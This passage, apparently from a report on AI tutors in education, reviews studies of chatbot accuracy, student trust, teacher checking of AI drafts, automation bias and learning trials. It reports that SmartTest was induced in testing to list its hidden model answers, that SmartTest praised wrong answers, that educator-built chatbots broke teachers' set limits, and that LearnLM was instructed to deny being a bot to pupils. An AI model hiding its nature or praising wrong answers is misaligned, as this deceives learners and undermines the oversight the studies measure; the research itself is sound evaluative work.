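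According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows*, Thesen and Park tracked how 190 medical students used NeuroBot TA in the autumns of 2023 and 2024. Students mainly used it to check facts, especially before exams, and seldom had long discussions with it. Checking facts is probably a good use of such a system, since the answer is often in a single passage. Some students found its limited scope frustrating, and Dartmouth warns that this could push them towards general chatbots with less quality control. A tutor that declines every question outside the course material may therefore make fewer errors, but students could still get wrong answers if they take those questions elsewhere.

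Dartmouth reports that students "overwhelmingly trusted" NeuroBot TA's curated knowledge more than general chatbots, but the figures in its announcement don't show that most students did. Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, more than a quarter mentioned trust and reliability in their comments, and nearly half thought the chatbot was a useful study aid. Students who didn't mention trust may still have trusted it. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the chatbot's answers were right.

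On Tanchuk and Taylor's criteria, NeuroBot TA does well on accountability, because the students knew who had chosen the sources and could complain to him. It is also fairly transparent about where its answers come from. Readers of the announcement alone can't tell how accurate it is. Thesen's motives seem good, but he was assessing his own chatbot in his own course, so he had an interest in the result and his students may have been reluctant to criticize it. On inclusivity, he hopes such tools will help most where classes are overcrowded and students rarely see an instructor. Those students would also have fewer people to tell them when the chatbot was wrong, so a good result at Dartmouth wouldn't show that it was safe for them.

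### A chatbot that marks the student's answers

SmartTest, by contrast, has a published record of many errors. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) describe how they built it and tried it in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong, in Australia, in late 2023. It ran on GPT-4. It gave students exercises and commented on their answers, instead of waiting for questions. Alimardani and Jane wrote the questions and model answers and put them in instructions that students couldn't see. They instructed SmartTest to offer hints and let the students work out the answers.

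In the first three of five test cycles, students worked through an invented case, such as one about whether someone who had taken a bicycle was guilty of larceny. In the last two, SmartTest asked a series of short questions. The researchers then read the conversations and counted those with at least one faulty response.

| Cycle | Task | Conversations | With a faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short case | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
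| 2 | More complicated case | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Case with the most detailed instructions | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short questions that needed some analysis | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Short questions with answers of a few words | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

These figures count conversations with at least one fault, so they don't mean that half of what SmartTest told students was wrong. If each conversation had eight replies and faults occurred independently, about 9% of replies in the worst cycle would be faulty. Alimardani and Jane also counted confusing feedback as a fault, along with cases where SmartTest praised a wrong or partial answer before giving the right one, because a student who reads "That's correct!" may not read the rest.

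SmartTest rarely invented facts, probably because it already had the right answers. It was worse at judging whether a student had given them. In one exchange, it praised a student's answer and then asked how much a guilty plea at least 14 days before trial would reduce a sentence. The student, apparently still responding to the praise, typed "yay". SmartTest called this "absolutely correct" and added, correctly, that the reduction was 10%. Giving a tutor better course material won't necessarily prevent errors like this.

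Both faults in the last cycle happened the same way. The question required two aims of sentencing, "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". Two students first answered "rehabilitation" and then, when asked for the other aim, "deterrence". SmartTest accepted this, although it corrected students who started with "deterrence" or gave both words together. Alimardani and Jane had tested many possible answers beforehand, but not in that order. With only 32 conversations, the true rate of faulty conversations for this exercise could plausibly be from about 1% to 21%.

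The researchers later used six newer models to replay five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. They ran each conversation three times and marked the replies out of five. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored about two points higher than GPT-4 on average, but o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower. In one case, a model's marks for the same conversation differed by 3.5 points between runs. All these models are now old, and five conversations are too few to rank them. Still, the results are a good reason to test a tutor again whenever its model changes, even if the new model is better at most things.

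SmartTest does poorly on accuracy, at least for complicated cases, but much better on accountability. Human tutors went over the exercises with the class afterwards, so students had a chance to unlearn the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers also published the errors of a tool they had built. They advise against using such chatbots as trustworthy tutors for questions with definite answers, but think they could help students practise arguing about open questions.

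Inclusivity was a problem because several court cases can support the same legal argument. Students sometimes cited a correct case that wasn't in the model answer, and the researchers had SmartTest tell them that the case wasn't on its list. A tutor that marked such answers wrong would penalise students for knowing a case its designers hadn't thought of.

Transparency was hard to achieve. The university's ethics committee barred Alimardani and Jane from receiving feedback directly from students or their tutors, so at first they didn't know that technical faults were interrupting some sessions. They also had a good reason to hide the model answers from students, since reading them would have spoiled the exercise, but when they tested the answers' security, they got SmartTest to list them all. Developers can disclose a tutor's sources and test results while still withholding the answers to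 an exercise.

### Reported trust and measured accuracy

After the last cycle, 55 law students took a survey, though not all answered every question. About 67% of those who answered either agreed that they felt confident in SmartTest's accuracy or neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 12% disagreed or strongly disagreed. That seems to leave about a fifth who strongly agreed. Because the 67% combines "agree" with "neither", nobody can tell how many students trusted the chatbot. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can check whether students who had received faulty feedback trusted it less.

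The survey more clearly separates students' trust in SmartTest from their willingness to use it. When they ranked three kinds of feedback, 52% put a human tutor's first, even with a delay of a day or more, 27% chose SmartTest's, and the rest preferred to have the tutor go over the answers in class. But 76% would rather have SmartTest than no practice questions. *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, an article republished by the University of Wollongong, states that nearly half preferred delayed human feedback and the rest were indifferent, but those figures come from a different question, about whether students would rather practise with a person or an AI.

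In *Epistemic Cognition and Uncertainty Navigation with a Domain-Specific AI Chatbot*, Li, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 12 students who had used a chatbot called Cyberbot in a cloud computing course. The students said they compared its answers with lectures and other sources, and looked elsewhere when an answer was vague or conflicted with those sources. The researchers call this "calibrated trust". These accounts of checking are encouraging, but students' own descriptions can't establish whether their trust matched the chatbot's accuracy.

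A university that wants to know whether its students trust a tutor too much has to measure both how much they trust it and how reliable it is. A survey showing 90% satisfaction helps predict whether students will use the tutor. But it is almost no help to Ruth in deciding whether to believe the tutor's answer on p-values, because her classmates can't easily detect its errors either.

### How chatbots fail after teachers set them up

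Many universities now let teachers build their own tutors by writing instructions for an existing model and attaching course files. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* describes such chatbots as relatively easy to develop but notes that there is little evidence of how students use them. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 chatbots built by educators during an online training programme on AI. The researchers compared what each chatbot did with what its builder had told it to do.

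| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step or structure the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Didn't explain what it was for or what to expect | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information for the learner | 27.1% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% |
| Broke a limit the teacher had set | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

Incorrect content was among the less common of these failures, but it still appeared in one conversation in ten, even though 91% of the chatbots had at least one reference file attached, such as a textbook or syllabus. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models from 2026 or had switched to them by the time Liu and her colleagues exported the data, so these failures aren't limited to models from 2023. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the marking. It agreed well with two human researchers on a sample of 45 conversations, but it may have missed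 errors that it would have made itself.

Skipped steps can reduce how much a student learns even when the tutor's explanations are accurate. A teacher might, for example, tell a tutor to ask for the student's attempt before explaining anything. If the tutor skips this, the student loses the practice the teacher had planned. The teacher's recommendation would then give the student good reason to believe the tutor but little reason to expect to learn from it.

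An average across chatbots can also badly mislead students who use a bad one. Chatbots gave away answers too early in only 8.6% of conversations overall, or about 77. But one chatbot did so in about 54% of its 113 conversations, accounting for roughly four-fifths of the cases.

The builders had generally tried their chatbots before releasing them. For the 35 chatbots in the table, 60% of the builders' conversations took place before any outside user arrived. But across the whole programme, builders spent a median of 1.3 minutes per conversation, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users. A teacher also knows the subject and what the chatbot should do next, so she is unlikely to type what a confused student would.

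Liu and colleagues then added a layer of software around ten of the chatbots. It left the teacher's instructions unchanged but extracted the required steps, kept them available throughout the conversation and added instructions to prevent the six failures in the table. The researchers randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or modified versions and asked them to play the intended user. The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.4 to 0.5, and the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and answers given away too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. These students weren't doing their own coursework, so the improvement may differ in a real class. No student could have made this change herself, which is a practical reason to share responsibility as Tanchuk and Taylor propose.

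### What a university's choice tells a student

When a university adopts a tutor, it gives students something like an expert's appraisal, which is one of Goldman's kinds of evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the university would also have adopted a bad tutor. Suppose Ruth initially thinks the tutor is equally likely to be good or poor at statistics. The table uses invented numbers to show how the university's decision should affect her view.

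| How the university decides | Chance of adopting a good tutor | Chance of adopting a poor one | Ruth's confidence that the tutor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it without testing | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Tests only its feedback on essays | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Tests it on statistics after announcing the launch | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Tests it on statistics and will drop it if it fails | 90% | 15% | 86% |

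In the third row, even an excellent test gives Ruth almost no evidence if she knows only that the chatbot was launched, because the university would nearly always have launched it whatever the results. She would learn much more from the results themselves, so a university that can't easily cancel a launch should at least publish them.

The test also has to be large enough. If a tutor goes wrong in one conversation out of 16, as SmartTest did in its best cycle, a lecturer who tries ten has a 52% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If she tries 50, the chance falls to 4%. Both figures assume she talks to the tutor as students do. Alimardani and Jane sometimes revised SmartTest's instructions more than 20 times before a class and still missed the order of answers that caused its last two faults. Asking some of last year's students to try the tutor would probably reveal more than asking another lecturer.

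### Who should do the finding out

One objection to the five criteria is that they require more than a student can find out. Ruth doesn't know why her university bought the tutor, whose questions the university used to test it, or whether the developer changed the model last week. If she had to find all this out before believing an answer, she would have no time left in the term to study statistics. By that standard, she could hardly believe her textbook either, since she doesn't know how the publisher checked it.

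*Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* reports that about 75% to 80% of medical students already use language models for their studies, largely without formal guidance from their institutions, and have to judge the models' accuracy and reliability on their own.

The best reply is that institutions should find these things out and tell students. An airline passenger can be justified in boarding without inspecting the engines if she has good reason to think that competent people inspected them and would have grounded a faulty plane. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, requires that institutions can independently validate a system's knowledge and logic, that people can trace its answers to authoritative sources, that its answers on the core curriculum stay consistent, and that its teaching methods are sound. All four requirements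 must be met. Anagnostopoulou, Grammatikos and colleagues carried out a structured risk assessment of an AI platform for science teaching in secondary schools (*An Empirical Study of Assessing and Mitigating Trustworthiness of Educational AI*), so this kind of work is possible outside a laboratory.

Alimardani and Jane found that writing and testing exercises for SmartTest took so long that, for small and medium-sized classes, the chatbot might add to teachers' work instead of reducing it. Universities that teach the same introductory statistics could share this work, as long as each one also checks the instructions and course files it adds.

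A harder problem is that a university that has paid for a tutor has an interest in finding that it works. Levy would point out that Ruth now has to decide whether to trust the university's testers. She can't avoid this entirely, but the university can make its claims easier to check. It might tell students that in August it asked the tutor 400 statistics questions, 100 of which contained a common mistake, and that the tutor was right on 97% of the ordinary questions and 88% of those with a mistake. It might add that it last repeated the test after an update in October, and that it will suspend the tutor if either figure falls below 85%. It could also name someone students can report errors to and, once the test is over, link to the questions so that others can repeat it.

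Ruth could read such a notice in a minute. She would learn to be more careful when she asks the tutor to confirm something she already believes, and she would have good reason to rely on the tutor for most other questions in the course. She still wouldn't know which of tonight's replies is wrong. Someone who knows statistics would have to read the replies to find out, ideally before she does.

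## Teachers who check or follow an AI's judgement

A university that wants someone to read every AI reply before students see it could look at the British trial of Google's LearnLM. In May and June 2025, 17 qualified teachers supervised the model while it tutored pupils on Eedi, an online maths platform. According to the trial's report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the teachers could approve, edit or replace each draft, and had to keep revising a message until they were happy to send it as their own.

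A teacher who approves an AI tutor's message vouches for it to the pupil, as Sparrow and Flenady think a person must. The teacher also takes over the job of catching mistakes from the pupil. The teacher's approval is a good reason to believe the message only if the teacher would probably have noticed a mistake in it.

### A tutor behind every message

The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. They worked through short units of multiple-choice questions, and the platform offered help when a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 pupils, the platform gave a written hint about the mistake behind the option they had chosen. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human working alone or LearnLM under supervision. LearnLM's task was easier than that of Ruth's tutor, because the platform gave it the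 question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Few of their changes corrected the maths. Of the changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions about an answer the pupil had already found. One tutor described pupils' typical response as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question, and 19.5% altered its tone, for example by removing emojis.

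| Help the pupil received | Then got the same question right | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM and human tutors were both much better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake. On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers estimated a probability of about 94% that supervised LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but not settled. They measured this difference on the same day, and pupils could switch between LearnLM and a human from one session to the next, so the trial couldn't show the effects of months with either. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used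 these when working alone, the trial may have understated the difference.

These results are for an AI with a qualified teacher reading every message. Trials of unsupervised tutors have had much more mixed results.

### Errors that nobody counted

The trial reported only five factual errors. LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, put a Chinese word in an English sentence, referred to three numbers when there were two, and twice misstated the answer a pupil had chosen.

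The report describes an audit of all the drafts, but the search for errors it sets out covered only the 926 that tutors had changed. After the trial, the researchers sorted these changes by purpose, with another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, making a first pass. Expert tutors then compared each original draft with its edited version and flagged any factual errors. This procedure would not have found a mistake in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged, so the count of five errors leaves out any that tutors missed, and the number of those is unknown.

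We can still estimate how many errors LearnLM might have made. If the tutors caught errors as often as the engineering students who judged GPT-5.1's solutions, LearnLM made five or six. If they caught half, it made ten. If they caught only 15%, the rate at which the statistics learners reported planted errors, it made about 33, and 28 of those reached pupils. Even then, fewer than 1% of the drafts would have been wrong. The tutors were qualified teachers reading short messages about school maths, so they probably caught far more than 15%. The total also depends on what counts as an error, since the tutors made about 310 changes for "factual or contextual clarity" and the researchers classed very few of those drafts as wrong.

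In a better audit, maths teachers who had not supervised the trial would check a random sample of the approved drafts. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the approved drafts were wrong.

The tutors' speed also matters. In an informal simulation after the trial, six tutors took on more and more role-played pupils until they couldn't keep up. They managed an average of 2.3 conversations at once on their own and 3.5 when LearnLM wrote the drafts. The researchers estimate that this would let a tutor handle about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35. Sessions in the trial had about eight turns, so at 41 sessions an hour and one draft per turn, a tutor would have about 11 seconds per draft, including time to read the pupil's message. That is long enough to spot a wrong highest common factor, but perhaps not a subtly misleading explanation.

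Pupils knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show them when. LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot, which included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. The reply was partly true, because a person had read and taken responsibility for each message. But a pupil who thinks a teacher wrote the message will assume the teacher worked through the maths, though a teacher can approve a draft without doing so.

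### Judging praise with an AI's advice

The Eedi tutors' catch rate is unknown because nobody separately recorded which drafts were wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which three specialists had decided the right answers beforehand. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone first studied guidelines saying that good praise is specific and credits effort instead of talent.

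Each participant judged 20 examples in each of five conditions. In one condition, they worked without AI. In the other four, they saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasons, with the relevant words of the praise highlighted, or with both reasons and highlighting. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20. Each cell of the table gives the figure for tutors, then for the other participants.

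| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| Verdict only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

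Written reasons made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, even though the reasons might have helped them spot mistakes. Highlighting had no clear effect on how much of either they accepted.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. When tutors saw the AI's reasons as well as its verdict, they rejected 5 percentage points less of its right advice and accepted 9 points more of its wrong advice. With 16 right verdicts and four wrong ones, they gained an average of 0.8 correct answers and lost about 0.4. If only 12 of the 20 verdicts had been right, they would have gained 0.6 and lost 0.7, so seeing reasons would have made them slightly less accurate. In the experiment, though, the effect of reasons on overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

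Non-tutors followed wrong advice more often than tutors did, yet they gained more from the AI. Raz's argument about authority predicts this, since the AI was more accurate than either group. Even with its help, neither group reached the AI's 80% accuracy. The tutors made more mistakes by rejecting right verdicts than by accepting wrong ones, because far more of the verdicts were right.

Following the AI is a good way to get answers right, but it is a poor way to check the AI, because a checker adds something only where the AI is wrong. Participants did badly on the examples that GPT-4 got wrong. Even without seeing its advice, they were wrong on about half of them, compared with about a quarter of the rest, so some examples were evidently hard for both the participants and GPT-4. Participants did even worse on these examples when they saw GPT-4's wrong verdict.

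These tutors were aged 18 to 29, and without AI they did no better than people with no tutoring experience, so their results don't show that experienced teachers are poor checkers. What counts as effective praise is partly a matter of opinion. The two senior tutors who helped to set the right answers didn't always agree, so some of the participants' mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements.

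### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A teacher who has a pupil's correct working in front of her and still lets the AI mark it wrong is probably showing this bias. Following an AI because it is usually right isn't automation bias if the person has no evidence against it in the case at hand.

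Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked for causes of the bias in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, though the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

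People who had to supply the right figure when they challenged the AI's did so less often and let more errors through. The effect was small, and they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed. But most software for teachers has the same design, in that a teacher can approve a draft with one click but usually has to write something better to reject it.

A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was too small or people were already trying. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than people who thought well of AI, but they also rejected more correct figures.

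That experiment can't show whether people would have checked a human's work more carefully, because everyone in it thought the figures came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise that either a colleague or an AI had supposedly graded 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8, and others saw one, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

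When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.59 points away. A regression estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade.

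Teachers also rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, but they let more of its harsh grade stand. This is another case in which trust and reliance didn't match, so a school can't assume that teachers who are suspicious of AI will correct it.

The AI label explains only a small part of the error, though. Teachers only had to count the right answers and double the total to find the fair grade, yet their grades were still off by well over a point when they believed a colleague had suggested the 5. Some may have had their own reasons for marking more strictly, but most of the error seems to come from starting with a suggested grade, whoever gave it.

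In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou describes the usual reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Research in other professions gives that reassurance a little more support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

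An AI can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a right judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times and a wrong judgement for its right one 29 times. The 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, but they could only occur when the expert was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those assessments must be higher. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The same might be true of teachers who mark in a hurry.

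### What teachers hand over

In ordinary use, teachers approve AI drafts about as often as the Eedi tutors did. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts from a platform where a teacher marks a short answer as right, partly right or wrong and an AI then drafts a comment. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. When they edited, they mostly made the comments shorter and simpler.

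Such a figure could mean that the drafts were good or that the teachers weren't reading them. The differences between teachers are more informative. About half never changed a draft, while a tenth changed roughly two-thirds of theirs. Some of this variation must reflect habit, though some may be due to chance or differences in the drafts they saw. For example, a teacher with an average likelihood of changing each draft would have a 37% chance of changing none if they reviewed only four.

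Teachers seem warier of AI when it gives a grade. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading platform. In the typical class, the AI graded 92% of submitted work. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 18% called its feedback incorrect or misleading and another 24% called it vague or unhelpful. One teacher found that the AI had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same test. Teachers generally liked the written comments better than the scores. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the same pilot, reports that teachers used the AI for a first round of feedback and decided the final grades themselves.

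A teacher may trust an AI's comments more than its scores only because faults in the comments are harder to see. A score out of 20 on a test worth 10 is easy to spot. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI feedback in an undergraduate software engineering course, the models identified misconceptions in only 5% to 7% of cases, far less often than human instructors did. Their tone was positive regardless of the quality of the work. A teacher who read only this feedback might find nothing false in it. To find a misconception it had missed, she would have to read the student's answer herself, which is the work she had hoped to avoid.

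Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, asked 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, which parts of their work they would hand over to AI. Nine accepted AI drafts or more extensive help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. Eleven refused to use it to encourage or comfort pupils. The researchers noticed that teachers tended to delegate a task when they had something independent to check the result against, such as a textbook or an answer key. One teacher used AI to generate twelve exam questions and found that only three or four matched the textbook. He kept using AI for question papers but compared each one with the book.

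Several government-school teachers marked quizzes themselves rather than leaving it to the AI, even when they had an answer key, because they expected pupils to look for signs of their effort. This evidence comes from interviews with a small group, and the researchers didn't observe any teaching. Still, the teachers' rule is a good one. A teacher who sets the objectives and has the textbook open can tell whether a lesson plan is useful, but if the AI also wrote the objectives, a plan that meets them shows only that the AI's output is consistent.

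*AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a study of a large first-year calculus course, reports that having an instructor check answers from an AI built for the course increased students' trust in it. The AI's errors were often subtle, so this extra trust was justified only if the instructor was good at catching them.

### How much a teacher's approval is worth

Suppose Ruth's statistics teacher uses an AI to draft comments on 300 short answers, and 5% of the drafts, or 15, contain a mistake. He can check a draft carefully, which takes a minute and catches 80% of mistakes, or skim it, which takes 12 seconds and catches 20%. He corrects every mistake he catches and never spoils a correct draft. The numbers are invented, apart from the flagging, which comes from a real system.

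| What the teacher does | Time | Wrong comments that reach students | Chance that a comment is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything unread | None | 15 | 95% |
| Skims all 300 | 1 hour | 12 | 96% |
| Checks 60 at random | 1 hour | 12.6 | 95.8% |
| Checks the 48 that the AI flags as doubtful | 48 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| Checks all 300 | 5 hours | 3 | 99% |

In every row except the first, the teacher could truthfully say that he had "looked over" the comments. But if he has only an hour and no help in choosing drafts, Ruth's confidence in the comments should be almost the same as if the AI had sent them without his approval.

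The teacher does much better when he knows which answers to check. The row for flagged drafts uses results from *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a grading system that sends a teacher the answers it grades with the least confidence. In a test on 180 student answers, the system sent on 16.1% of them, and these included 75% of the large grading errors. The 75% is a rough estimate because the test was so small. The system also can't flag errors it makes with high confidence, so random checks remain worthwhile here too.

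If the AI were right on only 70% of drafts, checking every draft at these rates would still leave 6% of comments wrong. If it were right on 99.9%, sending every draft unread would leave fewer than one comment in 300 wrong. A teacher's approval therefore matters most when the AI is moderately accurate. When the AI is very accurate, the teacher's time may be better spent on other things the Eedi tutors did, such as noticing that a pupil was fed up.

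The calculation treats the teacher's catch rate as fixed, but seeing the AI's answer can lower it. In the praise experiment, when tutors saw only the AI's verdict, they agreed with 79% of its right verdicts and 66% of its wrong ones. Their agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which should raise confidence in a verdict from 80% to about 83%. When they judged the same kind of example without seeing the verdict, they reached the AI's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 52% when it was wrong. That ratio, about 1.45, should raise confidence to 85%. When they saw written reasons, their agreement should raise confidence to only 82%.

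These differences are modest and come from group averages, but they make sense, because a judgement formed after reading the AI's answer is partly a copy of it. A teacher who approves everything is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and their approval adds no evidence that the AI is right. Judging first didn't take much longer. Tutors spent about 6.7 seconds on an example without AI, 5.9 when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10.3 when they also saw its reasons. Marking a whole essay before looking at the AI's grade would take far longer, but Ruth's teacher could mark a sample of 20 short answers first and see how often he and the AI disagreed.

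His department could also measure how well he checks by slipping ten drafts with known mistakes into the pile. If he catches eight, his approval is worth about as much as in the last row of the table, provided he has time to check. Telling him about the planted drafts might make him more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned that an AI made mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. But the two groups' estimates of how often it had been wrong didn't differ reliably, so the warning may not have made people better at catching particular errors.

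### Teachers outside their own subject

In the examples so far, the teacher has known more about the subject than the pupil. Now suppose a physics teacher takes over Ruth's statistics class for a term. She is a good teacher with a degree, but she last studied p-values 15 years ago and half remembers the wrong definition that Ruth believed. If the AI repeats that definition, she will approve it for the same reason Ruth accepted it.

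Beck and colleagues' results suggest which errors she would miss. Their participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, although those rules were on the screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report emissions from electricity.

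If three of the 15 wrong drafts contain slips and 12 contain mistakes about concepts, a teacher with these catch rates would find about six and miss about nine, even if she spent five hours checking all 300. She might also introduce errors into drafts that were right. If she did this to more than about 2% of them, students would receive more wrong comments than if she had sent every draft unread.

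One of the Punjab teachers, with 17 years' experience, tried to use AI to prepare an unfamiliar topic on differentiation. Two lessons failed, and the topic worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. From then on, the teacher read the textbook first and used AI once they understood the topic. Another teacher warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject will pass it on.

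The physics teacher can still improve the AI's comments. She can see when one is too long, too harsh or badly timed. Changes of pace and tone made up almost two-thirds of the Eedi tutors' edits. She can also compare a numerical answer with the answer key. But she can't vouch for an explanation that she doesn't understand herself. She is like Lackey's oncologist, who passes on a diagnosis but can't answer the patient's questions about it.

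Ruth doesn't know this. She hears that her teacher has checked the comments, and reasonably assumes that someone who teaches statistics has checked the statistics. Her belief may then be as well justified as anyone could ask of a student, even though the teacher's approval is almost no evidence that the statistics are right. The teacher can prevent this by asking a statistician to read the explanations, or by saying what she has and hasn't checked. She could write in a few seconds that she had compared the answers with the key but had not checked the explanations, and Ruth would then know which part to look up. The one pupil whom Farooq and his colleagues interviewed cared about what the teacher had done, accepting AI wording that conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work but not feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread.

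## Trials in which access to an AI tutor raised or lowered learning

Suppose that Ruth's university tests its AI tutor, publishes the results and has a statistician read the explanations, so she has good reason to believe each answer. She asks the tutor for the answers to all 40 of the term's practice exercises and hands them in. She is justified in believing the answers, but she may still fail the exam because she did none of the exercises herself.

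Researchers can test whether students learn less with an AI tutor by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a tutor and everyone later takes the same test. Such trials are rare. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that only 20 of more than 800 academic papers on AI in school education gave strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20 papers, students did better work while they had AI, but the results were mixed once they worked alone.

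### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an early trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

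The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had just their textbook and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ChatGPT at the time. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
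|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. The hints therefore largely prevented the harm, but students who had them seem to have learned no more than students with a textbook.

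Students took the exam straight after practicing, so the trial can't show whether the differences lasted. It also covered only one school and used a model that is now old. The journal *PNAS* published the trial in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which summarizes the results more fairly.

### Harm from errors and harm from copying

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes or by letting them skip the work. To measure its error rate, Bastani and her colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, with logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%. A student who believed everything it told her was therefore trusting an unreliable source, so she is a poor example of someone who has justified beliefs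 but learns little.

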